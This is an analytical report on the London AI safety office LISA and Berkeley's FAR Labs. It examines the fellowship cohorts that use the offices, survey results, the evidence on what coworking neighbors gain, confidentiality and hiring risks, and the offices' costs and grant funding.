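|---|---|---|
| ARENA | Take a four- to five-week course in machine-learning engineering | Held a course there in May and June 2026 |
| LASR Labs | Write a research paper in a small team over 13 weeks | Summer round ends on 16 October 2026, and the next starts in January 2027 |
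| Pivotal | Carry out a research project with a mentor | LASR Labs named it as a user when recruiting for January 2027 |
| MATS extension | Continue a MATS project for about four months | LASR Labs named it as a user when recruiting for summer 2025 |
| PIBBSS | Bring ideas from fields such as biology and social science to AI safety | LISA listed it in February 2025 |
| Catalyze Impact | Find a co-founder and start an organization | LISA listed it in February 2025 |

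The last three may still come, since LASR Labs gives only examples of the office's users.

ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is the program most like a school. Participants work through programming exercises in pairs. They build a language model from scratch and study its internals, train software agents that learn by trial and error, and write tests for dangerous behavior in AI models. They spend the last week on a project of their own.

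The MATS extension has few scheduled activities. Fellows have already spent ten weeks on the main programme and want time to finish their research. According to MATS, they see less of their mentors than before but can meet regularly with a research manager for help with planning. For the April to July 2024 extension, applicants needed a mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and funding they had secured themselves, usually from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund, another funder of AI safety work. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 who applied.

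Immigration rules help explain why London became the main base for the four-month extension. Visitors can get permission to do independent research in Britain for up to six months, while the United States typically limits visits to three.

LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research) puts fellows in teams of three or four under an experienced researcher, and each team writes an academic-style paper. For the round starting in January 2027, LASR Labs offers each fellow £15,000 for living expenses, plus food.

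FAR Labs has hosted fewer outside cohorts, as far as the public record shows. MATS was one of its main users in 2023. In 2024, about four of the 36 extension fellows worked there, 16 worked at LISA, and 16 worked remotely. Some of the remote fellows were already in the United States but preferred not to move to Berkeley.

### What ARENA's participants said

ARENA publishes a report on each course. The newest covers ARENA 8.0, which ran in May and June 2026. According to ARENA, 571 people applied, 27 started and 26 finished. Twelve of the 26 had a doctorate or were studying for one. Eight came from AI safety jobs, independent research or other fellowships, so the course isn't only for newcomers to the field.

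ARENA surveyed all 26 participants before the first day and again on the last, asking them to rate their skills and their experience of the course out of ten. Average confidence in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method of training, rose from 3.0 to 6.0, and in testing language models from 3.7 to 7.3. These ratings measure how competent participants felt, and ARENA reports no test of what they could do at the end. On average, participants guessed that learning the same material alone would have taken 9.6 weeks, about twice as long as the course. One thought the time saved mattered less than the "structure and motivation for it to actually happen".

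The figures for the course before it, ARENA 7.0, come from a survey with the same design, reported by ARENA.

| | ARENA 7.0 (January–February 2026) | ARENA 8.0 (May–June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | About 370 | 571 |
| Participants who finished | 29 | 26 |
| Average enjoyment of the course | 9.7 | 8.8 |
| Average rating for being at LISA | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| Participants who gave LISA a ten | 26 | 21 |
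| In a hiring process on the last day | 4 | 6 |
| Hiring processes credited to ARENA or LISA | 1 | 2 |

LISA's rating fell because of a few people. In the later course, 21 of 26 gave it a ten, so the other five must have given about seven on average to bring the overall average to 9.4. Nobody in the earlier course gave less than nine. Four participants in the later course complained that crowding hurt their concentration, and they may well be among the five.

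ARENA's question about LISA was also a poor measure of the office's value, because it asked participants how much "being in-person at the LISA offices" had contributed to their experience. A participant who loved learning in a room with 25 other people would answer ten, even if a hotel conference suite would have worked just as well. ARENA could separate the effect of the office from the effect of meeting in person by asking participants to compare LISA with an ordinary classroom, or by running one course elsewhere.

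The written comments are more informative because they mention things a hotel couldn't offer. Participants repeatedly said they learned most about the wider field over lunch and dinner with people from outside the course. When asked for their most valuable gain, 18 mentioned machine-learning skills and 12 mentioned personal connections, some of which were surely with other participants.

ARENA may also be inclined to favour LISA, because James Fox, one of LISA's founders, advised it on both courses and it wants to keep using the office. But ARENA did report the complaints about noise, which suggests it wasn't only trying to flatter its host.

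### Where fellows went next

On the last day of ARENA 8.0, six participants had full-time jobs in AI safety that would start within four months. All six had accepted or been offered these jobs before the course began, so the jobs can't be attributed to ARENA. Six more were in a hiring process, eight were applying for jobs, five planned to apply later, and one was going into a neighboring field. In 2025, eight participants in ARENA's fifth course had firm offers when it ended, but most of them already had those offers when they arrived.

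Two of the six hiring processes began because the participants were at ARENA and LISA. ARENA calls these "counterfactual placements", which is premature because neither person had a job yet, and either might have found a similar opening another way. Across both 2026 courses, three of 55 participants credited a hiring process to ARENA or LISA. But participants were asked on the last day of their course, and a survey six months later would show much more.

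MATS followed up with the 36 fellows from its 2024 extension after about five months, and 18 responded. Six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programmes and three had no paid position. One had co-founded a new safety organization, Decode Research. Most had wanted to join an existing organization, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a leading AI company and then did so.

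LISA was founded to help people who had finished MATS without a job. The extension gave them four more months, a research manager and a desk if they wanted one. About three-quarters published their work in some form. A third of those who responded were still independent researchers months later, so the extension seems better at helping people finish research than at getting them hired.

MATS had 16 fellows at LISA and 16 working remotely in the same programme, but it didn't report the two groups' outcomes separately. Comparing them would have given better evidence of what the office adds than a satisfaction score does, though it wouldn't have been a proper experiment because fellows chose where to work.

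LASR Labs reports a higher figure, saying that 90 percent of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Their employers include Apollo Research, OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute. LASR also says that all five papers from its 2024 cohort got into workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and that four of its five groups in 2023 had a paper accepted at a workshop or conference. Workshops are usually easier to get into than the main conference, but LASR later reported three main-conference papers at NeurIPS 2025.

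LASR gives the 90 percent figure in an advertisement to applicants, without saying how many alumni it counted or how long after the programme it counted them. It also recruits people who want to join a technical safety team within a year, many of whom would probably have found such work anyway. The figure can't be compared directly with MATS's, which includes people with no job. We found no comparable outcome figures from Pivotal.

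Some people also attend several of these programmes. ARENA alumni have gone on to MATS, LASR Labs and Pivotal, so more than one programme could count the same researcher as a success. Adding up the programmes' figures would therefore overstate how many people LISA's cohorts have brought into the field.

### From a borrowed desk to a job

Member organizations can use the cohorts to find staff. A founder who can fund only one researcher takes a large risk if she hires on the basis of a CV and two interviews. If the candidate spends five weeks in the same office, she can see how he explains an idea at lunch and ask his teachers about him, and he can learn whether he wants to work for her.

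In a testimonial published by LISA, Leap Labs head Jessica Rumbelow said the company's first full-time researcher was an ARENA graduate "who I first met in the office", and that she valued LISA as a hiring pipeline. This is the clearest public example of a cohort helping a member organization grow.

However, the two may have met before LISA opened in September 2023. ARENA's second course ran from 22 May to 30 June that year, and the third was still to come when Callum McDougall, ARENA's founder, wrote his testimonial for LISA. If Rumbelow wrote hers at about the same time, her new researcher must have taken one of the first two courses. The graduate could have stayed in London and met her at LISA that autumn. But McDougall says the second course shared offices with MATS fellows and other safety organizations, so they could also have met there. The hire supports the idea of putting trainees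 and employers in one building, but LISA may not have brought them together.

In MATS's testimonial for LISA, Henry Sleight wrote that one fellow in the MATS extension that began in late 2023 accepted a job at a LISA member organization, and several others started research projects with LISA members they hadn't worked closely with before. He also wrote that the extension "would not have been possible without LISA", because MATS had only one team member in London and needed somebody else to run an office. McDougall named Apollo Research and Leap Labs among the organizations that had hired participants from his second course.

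Both men sat on LISA's advisory board, as Rumbelow did, and advisers might exaggerate how pleasant the office is. But they are unlikely to make up a colleague, so their specific claims are still useful.

ARENA also brings employers to its participants. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research gave two talks during ARENA 8.0, one of them about careers. Recruiting this way favors organizations that can hire soon. A founder who meets a promising participant in June but doesn't receive a grant until November is unlikely to benefit unless the two stay in touch.

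### Catalyze Impact

Catalyze Impact, a nonprofit incubator, aims to create new organizations, whereas the other programmes train researchers and produce organizations as a by-product. According to its *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator Pilot Program*, it first hoped to use LISA for two months of a three-month programme for up to 20 people, starting in early 2024. The pilot ran in the winter of 2024–25, with only one month in London.

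According to Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Incubation Program Applications Open*, applicants needed either a plan for a research organization or a willingness to join someone who had one. Catalyze looked for technical researchers, people with experience running organizations, and all-rounders who could do some of both. Those with organizational experience didn't need a research background, but they did need a reasonable understanding of AI safety, about as much as a BlueDot Impact course provides.

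In November and December, participants worked online on small joint projects to find out whether they could work together as co-founders. Each participant then decided whether to continue with a particular partner, and Catalyze judged whether the pair should go on. Those who continued came to London in January to prepare for fundraising and start building their organizations. They could talk to experienced founders and request a stipend.

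Catalyze also introduced them to donors. Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Seed Funding Network* describes a group that considers three to six proposals a round and aims to give new nonprofits about $50,000 to $300,000. Donors can choose what to fund themselves or let an independent expert decide. An office helps least with this part of incubation, since the other people working there can criticize a plan but rarely fund it.

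More than 200 people applied, and the pilot ended with 11 organizations. Their work varied, according to Catalyze Impact's profiles. TamperSec was building a box that detects physical tampering with AI hardware. Luthien wanted to turn research on AI control (keeping a system safe even if it works against its operators) into software that companies could use. More Light offered protection to people who report wrongdoing at AI companies. Netholabs recorded the brain activity of mice, as a step toward simulating a whole brain.

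At least seven of the 11 listed only one founder, which is surprising for a programme built around finding a co-founder. Some founders may have arrived with their own project and never found a good partner. Others may have tried working with someone and decided against it, and it is much better to end a bad partnership after six weeks than after two years. Still, if pairing was the main service, it seems to have worked in a minority of cases.

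Some of the organizations had also started before the pilot began. TamperSec's team had been working full-time since September 2024 and had support from several other programmes. Catalyze said participants thought the pilot had either made their organization possible or sped it up by 11 months on average. Founders can't know this with any precision, and 11 months is several times the length of the programme. Catalyze could get a better estimate by asking the applicants it narrowly turned down whether they started an organization anyway.

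The organizations' next obstacle was funding. Anchor Research, which tests how AI systems behave over days or weeks, was seeking the least, $50,000, and TamperSec the most, up to $2 million. Luthien already had a seed grant covering part of its costs.

The number of organizations has since grown to about 15, according to a copy of Catalyze's website that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026. The copy says most of them had raised "6 or 7 figures", which means at least $100,000, assuming Catalyze meant dollars. That is encouraging, because outside funders had to be persuaded separately. But the total includes every organization Catalyze has incubated, and Catalyze doesn't seem to have published how many are still active. In autumn 2025 Catalyze Impact was hiring people to find founders and run more programmes, but it isn't clear whether those will use LISA.

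LISA's contribution to the pilot was useful but small. Founders could spend January there around other safety researchers, and Catalyze thanked the office's staff, but Catalyze itself selected the founders, helped them look for partners and introduced them to donors. Most of the organizations did not settle near the office. Wiser Human, Netholabs and Live Theory gave London as their base, and More Light gave both London and San Francisco, but most of the others were in the United States or Germany.

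### Crowded weeks and empty desks

A fellowship cohort adds many people to the office at once. During ARENA 8.0, participants complained about noise, talks held beside the main working area, and too little space to walk between desks. Some had trouble with the entry app and a new turnstile. ARENA attributed this to LISA's growing popularity. Other participants enjoyed the bustle, but they were on a five-week course. A researcher trying to finish a paper there may feel differently about sharing the office with 26 new people, but ARENA didn't survey long-term members.

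When a cohort leaves, the office has the opposite problem of empty desks. ARENA's two courses in 2026 took up ten weeks in total, with a gap of more than 15 weeks between them. LASR Labs' summer round began about three weeks after the second course and lasts 13 weeks. A block of desks used only by those three groups would have been empty for more than half the year. LISA presumably fills much of the gap with Pivotal and other groups, but it can't fill it perfectly when each programme sets its own dates. An office that depends on a mix of programmes like LISA's has to plan to pay rent in the quiet months too.

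Desks can also go unused during a cohort's stay. Of the fellows who signed up to use LISA during the 2024 MATS extension, 58 percent worked there regularly, 25 percent came less often and 17 percent hardly came at all. LISA invoiced each fellow separately, which MATS said made extra work for everybody. Billing MATS for all the desks together would be simpler, but MATS would then pay for desks that fellows didn't use.

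Constant turnover limits what fellows and members get from each other. A member who befriends a fellow in week two may have to say goodbye in week five, and after several cohorts may stop trying to meet new ones. Fellows don't always introduce themselves either. Some extension fellows felt isolated after the busier main programme, and alumni advised their successors to meet people at the office even if it meant "awkwardly walking up to them".

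LISA can arrange some introductions without giving anyone a desk. It invited 30 fellows from two Cambridge programmes to its *Dine & Align* dinner with local researchers, and planned the seating around what the guests were working on. Sixty-one people attended. A founder can't learn from one dinner how someone works over five weeks, but the dinner uses the office in the evening, when many desks are free.

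## What members gain from working side by side

Someone with a desk at LISA can talk to the same researchers every day for a year, while a dinner guest has one evening to meet people. Desk neighbors can answer each other's technical questions, criticize each other's ideas, introduce each other to useful people or start a project together.

Most of the evidence comes from testimonials that LISA published, apparently within months of opening. The specific events they describe are again stronger evidence than the praise. FAR.AI doesn't seem to have published similar accounts from members of FAR Labs.

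### Four kinds of help

Members can get quick answers to technical questions. Joseph Miller, a research engineer at FAR.AI, was studying a paper by Arthur Conmy for follow-up work he wanted to do, and at LISA he could ask Conmy questions directly, according to LISA's testimonials from visiting researchers. He also had useful conversations with Hoagy Cunningham about autoencoders.

A paper usually leaves out what its author tried without success, and a stranger may hesitate to write and ask. Miller could have emailed Conmy, but in person he could follow up as soon as he heard the first answer. Misunderstanding someone else's method can waste weeks, and a ten-minute conversation could prevent that. Miller said that the people he met had improved his work, but he didn't estimate how much time they saved him.

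Criticism is harder to document. Henry Sleight of MATS wrote that LISA's members asked valuable questions when fellows presented their work. Will Saunter of BlueDot Impact said that talking to researchers had helped his team "deepen the theories of change" for its courses, meaning its account of how a course would make AI safer. This is plausible, because the researchers at the next desks know what newcomers to their field usually lack. However, none of the testimonials mentions a plan that was dropped or redesigned after a neighbor objected. Such an example would be the best evidence that the criticism is useful, but people rarely publicize the ideas they abandon.

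According to LISA's testimonials, contacts at the office helped BlueDot Impact when it needed more facilitators at the last minute for in-person workshops with the British government. The facilitators had to know the subject, be in London and be available. An office full of AI safety researchers is one of the few places where an organizer can find several such people in an afternoon.

Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Labs wrote that members could often personally refer each other to the right people, which made it "far easier" to work with government and other labs. She gave no example, but Saunter mentioned a civil servant who regularly worked from BlueDot's office and could talk to researchers there. Through such contact, officials can get technical explanations and researchers can learn what officials need to know.

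Joint projects may be the most valuable gain, but they are also the hardest to attribute to the office. Marius Hobbhahn said that being at LISA had led to "multiple research collaborations" for Apollo Research, but he didn't name the partners or the papers. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind praised an interpretability paper by Conmy and Callum McDougall, who both used LISA as their office during MATS. But Nanda was mentoring both of them, so they would probably have worked together anyway. The MATS extension provides better evidence, because some fellows began projects with LISA members they had barely worked with before, though Sleight didn't say what came of those projects.

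### Arranging for people to meet

Miller had an obvious reason to talk to Conmy. Most neighbors have no such reason, so both operators arrange occasions for them to meet.

Shared meals are the simplest benefit. When caterers bring lunch for everyone, people from different organizations end up eating together without an invitation. Hobbhahn mentioned many useful discussions over lunch and dinner.

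FAR.AI also ran lightning talks, "lunch & learn" sessions, workshops and happy hours at FAR Labs, according to *What's New at FAR.AI*. A lightning talk is a very short presentation. It saves a newcomer a lot of time because she can tell 40 people about her work in five minutes, and the few who are interested can find her afterward. LISA's strategy overview lists much the same activities, along with hackathons and discussion groups.

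FAR.AI's main regular event is a seminar at FAR Labs. It describes the series as weekly, but its *FAR Seminar* page lists only 21 sessions between February 2024 and October 2025, or about one a month, though the list may be incomplete. The speakers included Hobbhahn and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning. At least five sessions were about policy or campaigning, including one on a proposed treaty to stop the development of superintelligence. A member who studies the internals of language models will hear about subjects she would probably never look up.

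Seminars are better at bringing in outside ideas than at getting neighbors to talk to each other, since most of the audience listens. A smaller event can do more to start those conversations. FAR Labs and Ai Salon, a discussion group founded in San Francisco, planned a series of evenings with a single moderated conversation instead of a talk. For a session on who funds AI safety, they scheduled dinner, 90 minutes of discussion, and another half hour for people to keep talking. They asked guests to arrive before the discussion began and chose them partly by how much interest they showed when registering.

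LISA went further with the seating plan at its dinner for the Cambridge fellows. It also helped run a session for people who had just been to an Effective Altruism Global conference, where much of the AI safety field meets. LISA's public calendar listed more than 50 sign-ups. People often never write to the contacts they make at a conference, so a follow-up session a few days later is sensible.

At FAR Labs, the community manager and the space manager share this organizing work. FAR.AI's *Co-working Space Manager* advertisement also listed tracking member satisfaction among the space manager's duties. A manager who shows new members around the office is in a good position to tell them who else in the building works on the same problems.

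### How many neighbors are useful?

The number of possible pairs in an office grows much faster than its membership. Among n people there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so an office of 40, about the size of FAR Labs, has 780. An office of 120, the size LISA once budgeted for, has three times as many people but 7,140 pairs, about nine times as many.

This overstates the benefit of large offices, because members don't have nine times as much time to talk. Suppose each member has time for five useful one-on-one conversations a week.

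| Members | Possible pairs | Conversations a week | Largest share of pairs that can talk in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 780 | 100 | 13% |
| 120 | 7,140 | 300 | 4% |

The number of conversations only triples, and each person still has five. Five is a made-up number, but any fixed number gives the same pattern.

Many pairs also gain little from the office. If FAR Labs' 40 members came from four organizations of ten people each, 180 of the 780 possible pairs would be colleagues who would know each other anyway. Some of the other 600 would have little to discuss, such as a fundraiser and an engineer who builds tests for language models. Others would sit at opposite ends of the building and rarely meet.

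A larger office still has an advantage when a member needs rare expertise. If one researcher in 40 understands a certain training method well, an office of 40 will have one such person on average and an office of 120 will have three. The member only has to find one of them, and LISA's online chat group helps because she can ask everyone at once. Beyond a certain size, members probably gain more from knowing who works on what than from having another 20 people in the office.

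### A study of start-ups and their neighbors

*Proximate (Co-)Working* (Roche, Oettl and Catalini, 2024) measures how much the distance between rooms matters in one of the largest technology coworking hubs in the United States. Over 30 months from August 2014, 251 start-ups rented rooms there. When a room became vacant, the hub gave it to a start-up from its waiting list, so the start-ups didn't choose their neighbors. If they had, similar companies might have settled near each other, and it would be hard to tell whether they had learned from each other or were alike from the start. The researchers also checked that traits such as industry didn't predict which start-ups ended up close together.

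The researchers used software choices as a sign that one start-up had learned from another. A database showed which web tools each start-up used on its site and since when. In 53 percent of the 10,840 pairs of start-ups on the same floor, one had adopted a tool that the other already used. Much of that must have been coincidence, because some web tools are popular everywhere, so the relevant test is whether it happened more often between close neighbors.

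Working close together had a small effect on which tools start-ups adopted. Those within 20 meters' walk of each other were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have adopted a neighbor's tool. Start-ups farther apart on the same floor influenced each other no more than those on different floors. To check that the effect wasn't due to chance, Roche and colleagues randomly reassigned which pairs counted as close 1,000 times, and only two of those runs produced an effect as large as the real one.

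The average start-up had about 11 others within 20 meters. At an increase of 2.5 percentage points for each neighbor, that adds roughly one adoption for every four start-ups.

The effect of being within 20 meters varied with the kind of tool and the kind of neighbor.

| Case | Increase in the chance of adopting a neighbor's tool |
|---|---|
| All tools and pairs | 2.5 points |
| Tools with many alternatives | 2.5 points |
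| Tools with few alternatives | None |
| A type of tool the start-up had never used | 3.0 points |
| Neighbor in a similar market | 1.4 points |
| Neighbor in a different market | 3.7 points |

A neighbor's experience is most useful when there are many options and the start-up doesn't know the area. Neighbors in different markets matter more, probably because two companies in the same business may already follow the same news and know the same people. A company in another business is much easier to learn from if it is next door.

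Kitchens and other common areas extended the effect to start-ups 21 to 30 meters apart, but only if the shortest walk between them went through one of these areas. *Startup Chemistry and the Coworking Environment*, the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study's working paper, puts the increase for those pairs at more than four points.

Roche and colleagues think conversation explains most of this. The hub held a lunch every Friday for about 250 people and recorded their order of arrival. Close neighbors were more likely to arrive together, and pairs that attended more lunches together adopted more of each other's tools. This part of the evidence is weaker because nobody assigned start-ups to lunches, so two companies that already found each other useful may have chosen to go together. Although the lunches were weekly, only 11 percent of pairs attended the same one during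 2016, partly because start-ups came and went. Start-ups with little in common were less likely to go to the same lunches, although they adopted more from each other when they did.

The study also found that start-ups with moderately varied neighbors were the most likely to raise funding, but only if they came to the lunches. However, only about 21 of the 251 start-ups raised a first round of investment, and about eight raised more than $1 million. Those numbers are too small to support much advice, and ambitious founders may have been more likely to attend the lunches anyway.

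The study's most important limit for LISA and FAR Labs is that everyone in it already worked in the hub. Roche and colleagues compared near neighbors with distant ones, so they can't say whether a start-up would have done better or worse in its own office. They also left out the ground floor, where individuals used hot desks, and many people at LISA work in similar open-plan areas. In an office for 40 people, most desks may be within 20 meters of each other.

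A start-up may also copy a bad choice, so adopting a tool doesn't always mean benefiting from it. Choosing software for a website is also much easier than choosing a research question. Nonprofits that share a goal may be more willing than companies to explain what they have learned, which would make the effect larger, but they also compete for the same grants. The paper notes that the study covered one hub, mostly digital companies and a single type of decision.

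The findings still suggest some easy experiments. An operator could seat a policy group beside a technical one, or put the coffee machine between two organizations that never talk to each other. FAR.AI already rearranges desks when organizations grow or leave, so it could test new seating plans without any extra moves.

### What neighbors cost each other

Every quick answer takes up somebody else's time. Miller gained from his conversation with Conmy, but Conmy had to stop what he was doing. The burden falls mostly on the few people everyone wants to ask. If each of the other 119 people in an office of 120 asked the same expert one question a month, she would get five or six questions every working day. She would probably start working from home, and her neighbors would lose her help.

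Both operators try to help members concentrate, mainly by providing private offices and phone booths. FAR.AI named reducing distractions among its first aims for FAR Labs. LISA's membership terms describe a balance between growing a diverse community and keeping the office "research-focused". Neither operator seems to have published rules about noise or interruptions, although FAR Labs' office handbook may contain some. The complaints from ARENA's participants suggest that LISA doesn't always get the balance right. Private offices also make the people inside them harder to meet.

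Neighbors can also make each other's opinions too similar. LISA tries to admit people with different research agendas, but those people then eat together every day and hear the same speakers. The start-up study should worry an operator because what it measured as learning could also be copying. Start-ups followed their neighbors most when they had many options and no experience of their own, which is also the position of a new researcher choosing an agenda in AI safety. If five teams adopt a method because the people beside them use it, and the method turns out to be useless, all five have wasted their time.

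McDougall saw the opposite effect in ARENA's second course, which shared offices with MATS fellows and safety organizations before LISA opened. He wrote that discussions and talks there helped participants develop their "inside views", opinions they had worked out themselves rather than taken from experts. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether people in the office feel free to disagree.

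In *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space*, FAR.AI said it wanted the office to welcome many viewpoints, and outsiders help with this. The discussion questions for the evening with Ai Salon included whether money from effective altruist philanthropy favors some research agendas over others, and which groups current funding overlooks. Many people at FAR Labs depend on that money, so they might not raise either question over lunch.

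Confidentiality is a harder problem. LISA's founders wanted to keep sensitive conversations away from strangers. But another AI safety researcher who overhears a way to get past a model's safeguards will understand it immediately, which a stranger probably wouldn't, and may know somebody who would like to hear it. Members are also more likely to talk freely around each other than around strangers, because they trust each other more.

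The mix of people at LISA adds to the risk of leaks. When the office was announced, its users included remote researchers affiliated with Anthropic and with Lakera, an AI security company, while Apollo Research was testing AI models in the same space. Visitors and guests at evening events also come through. No leak has been publicly reported at either office, but a leak in a lunch conversation would be very hard to trace.

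LISA's published membership terms contain no confidentiality rule. LISA could withdraw a careless member's membership, but only after the damage was done. Members might sign stricter terms when they join, and many already owe confidentiality to their own employers. In practice, an organization with secrets has to protect itself by booking a meeting room for sensitive calls and telling its staff what they can't discuss at lunch. An operator could make this easier with a rule that members may always decline to say what they are working on, without anyone taking offense.

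The last drawback is that an organization can lose staff to a neighbor. Leap Labs gained its first full-time researcher through the kind of contact that a shared office encourages, and another organization could lose one the same way, to a neighbor that has already seen the researcher at work. Losing one person would seriously set back a team of three, and the founder may have spent months training that person.

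This may not be a loss for the field, since the researcher still works on AI safety and has presumably found a job that suits him better. LISA takes a similar view of residents who leave for safety jobs in industry. But a founder who expects to lose people may keep her best researcher away from shared lunches, which would defeat the purpose of sharing an office.

Neither operator seems to have published a rule against members hiring from each other. A strict ban would be a bad idea because it would trap people in jobs they want to leave. It could also be illegal, since agreements between employers not to hire each other's staff can break competition law in Britain and the United States. A custom of encouraging researchers to tell their employers early when they are thinking of moving would do less harm. It would give founders time to look for a replacement, perhaps among the next group of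 fellows.

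## What a desk costs and who pays

Both operators pay for their offices with dues from members and grants from donors. Many members also live on grants, so the same donor may help pay for a desk twice, once through a grant to the operator and once through a grant to the member who uses it.

FAR.AI distinguished between dues and grants more clearly than LISA did. In October 2023, it wrote that dues covered the day-to-day costs of FAR Labs, while grants would pay for programmes, outside visitors and workshops. The office was running "at cost/a slight loss", and FAR.AI hoped members would eventually pay for all of it.

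Fox and colleagues charged LISA's long-term residents to cover costs, but at rates that depended on each resident's circumstances. Open Philanthropy and a smaller funder, Lightspeed Grants, paid for the first six months, according to LISA's appeal on Manifund.

### What members pay

FAR.AI doesn't publish its dues. *Programs* says only that longer memberships are "priced to cover operational costs". LISA does publish its prices, and in August 2025 it charged the following, including VAT, Britain's 20 percent sales tax.

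| | Day | Week | Month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot desk (any free desk) | £30 | £120 | £450 |
| Dedicated desk or private office | Not offered | Not offered | £648 |
| Lunch and dinner | £17 | £85 | £340 |

The £648 is presumably per person. With meals, a dedicated desk costs £988 a month, or nearly £12,000 a year, so an organization of five would pay about £59,000 a year. Someone who comes in twice a week would pay less at the daily rate, since the monthly hot-desk rate only becomes cheaper after 15 days in a month.

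Programmes pay for meals separately too. At these prices, a desk for one fellow on LASR Labs' 13-week programme would cost about £1,940 and food about £1,020. Together, that equals about a fifth of the £15,000 that LASR Labs offers each fellow for living expenses. LISA may give programmes a discount for booking many desks, but it doesn't advertise one.

LISA's prices are a little below commercial ones. Level39, a technology hub in London, charges £440 a month for a hot desk, while LISA charges £375, about 15 percent less (both before VAT). Mox, a coworking space in San Francisco, rents private offices from $3,200 a month for four people and charges $800 for each extra person. That is $9,600 a year per person, including subsidized meals.

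LISA may reduce the price of a hot desk for people who couldn't otherwise afford to do "leading AI safety research". The founders had been more generous in their announcement, writing that they never wanted money to be a barrier and that people who couldn't pay should still get in touch. LISA hasn't published its rules for discounts or how many people get one. The only concession FAR Labs has published is the free visit of up to four weeks.

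### Grants to FAR Labs

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) has made two grants specifically for FAR Labs. Open Philanthropy reports that the first, in March 2023, was for $280,000. Good Ventures, the foundation that provides much of Open Philanthropy's money, reports that the second, in 2024, was for $1.7 million over three years.

The second grant averages about $567,000 a year, or about $14,000 for each of 40 members, which is more than Mox charges for a place in a private office. The $14,000 figure doesn't measure each member's discount, because FAR.AI may be using much of the grant for visitors and events, as it said it would in 2023, and may not be spending the money evenly over the three years. The 40 members also include FAR.AI's own staff. The figure would be nearly $19,000 with 30 outside members and about $11,000 with 50 members of any kind.

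Calculating the subsidy per desk requires knowing what the office costs to run and how much members pay toward it. FAR.AI doesn't appear to have published either number. Its published tax filings for 2022 to 2024 cover the whole organization. They include, for example, $1.46 million in research grants that it passed on to other people in 2024, according to Siviq, a site that reproduces that year's filing.

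The 2024 filing puts a rough ceiling on dues. FAR.AI had $24.3 million in revenue that year, according to Longterm Wiki's *Far Ai Inc*, with 95.7 percent from contributions and about $1 million from everything else. If FAR.AI counted dues as payment for a service and not as donations, its members together paid less than $1 million. They probably paid much less, because that amount would also include any bank interest and any consulting fees from AI companies.

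It isn't clear how close FAR Labs has come to covering its costs with dues alone. FAR.AI announced that aim before it received the second grant, which was six times the size of the first. Dues may have fallen short, or they may cover the daily costs and FAR.AI may have wanted to do more for visitors and the wider field. In April 2024, Open Philanthropy separately granted $1.8 million over two years for FAR.AI's events and outreach, so the office grant didn't have to pay for all of that work.

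### LISA's three budgets

In its early appeal on Manifund, LISA showed donors three versions of its annual budget, each for an office with room for 120 researchers.

| Version | What it pays for | Cost per year | Per person, 120 people | Per person, 80 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | LISA's staff and minimal office functions | $1.22 million | About $10,000 | About $15,000 |
| Core | The above, plus subsidized space for individuals and new organizations | $2.28 million | $19,000 | $28,500 |
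| Core + Fellowships | The above, plus ten research fellowships | $3.74 million | Not comparable | Not comparable |

LISA gave the $10,000 figure, which assumes that every place is taken. The last column shows what happens if a third are empty and costs stay the same. Spreading the third budget over 120 people would be misleading, because most of the extra money would go to ten of them.

The second and third budgets differ by $1.46 million, but ten fellowships at about $100,000 each would account for only about $1 million of that. The remaining $460,000 might be for research expenses or for managing the fellowships. LISA didn't explain it in the appeal but invited donors to ask for details.

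It's also unclear whether the budgets show the full cost of the office or only what LISA needed on top of dues. The phrase "subsidised office space" suggests that members would still have paid for their desks under the basic budget. LISA's later prices are consistent with this, since 120 dedicated desks at the 2025 price would bring in about £778,000 a year before VAT, and the core budget is about £835,000 a year larger than the basic one at the exchange rate LISA used. So the basic budget may have covered the staff, and the extra money in the core budget may have let donors take over most of the rent. The similarity between the two figures could be a coincidence, because the prices are from more than a year later.

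If the core budget was instead the full cost of the office, LISA's current prices are heavily subsidized. Dues would cover about 43 percent of that cost even if every desk were taken all year.

### What LISA received

Public records show four grants from Open Philanthropy to LISA.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | $237,000 | General support |
| July 2024 | £563,600 (about $739,000) | General support |
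| March 2025 | £1,268,000 (about $1.65 million) | General support |
| Unclear | £640,000 (about $821,000) over two years | Coworking space |

The first comes from Open Philanthropy's record, the second from Good Ventures' *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support* (2024), and the third from Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)*. Open Philanthropy also recorded the grant for the coworking space.

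The four grants total about $3.4 million, less than LISA wanted for a single year of its most expensive plan. Ignoring inflation, the March 2025 grant would pay for about 16 months of the basic budget, or eight to nine months of the core budget. General support lets LISA decide how to divide the money between staff, rent and discounts.

Coefficient Giving doesn't appear to have announced a grant to LISA in 2026. LISA was busy that spring and could have been paying for its work with dues, other donations, the rest of the 2025 grant or an unannounced grant.

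LISA had about £26,000 in the bank on 30 June 2024, according to Endole's figures from its accounts. That would have covered ten days of the basic budget, at about £2,600 a day. LISA was still solvent, with total assets of £517,000 and debts of £214,000, but most of those assets were not cash. They were perhaps a rent deposit, furniture or grant money it was still waiting for. Open Philanthropy awarded the £563,600 grant the following month.

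These accounts don't show how much LISA earned from dues, because small British companies don't have to publish their income. Charities face stricter rules, but in June 2026 the Charity Commission's entry for LISA still had no figures for income or spending. LISA's accounts for the year to June 2025 were due at the companies register by 31 March 2026 and should show whether it had built up a larger reserve.

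### Depending on one funder

LISA received its three general-support grants eight months apart. Office leases usually last for years, and organizations choosing an office want to know it will stay open. LISA told donors that long-term stability was "incredibly important" for its members, but asked for at least 12 months of funding, probably because it didn't expect anyone to promise more.

A large reserve would help LISA survive a rejected application. It could also look for other donors, and said in its appeal that it was seeking money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of AI safety work. Raising dues would be harder because Open Philanthropy also funds some of the organizations that pay them, including ARENA. Open Philanthropy gave £1,256,600 to Arcadia Impact, partly for LASR Labs and partly for LEAH, another office in London.

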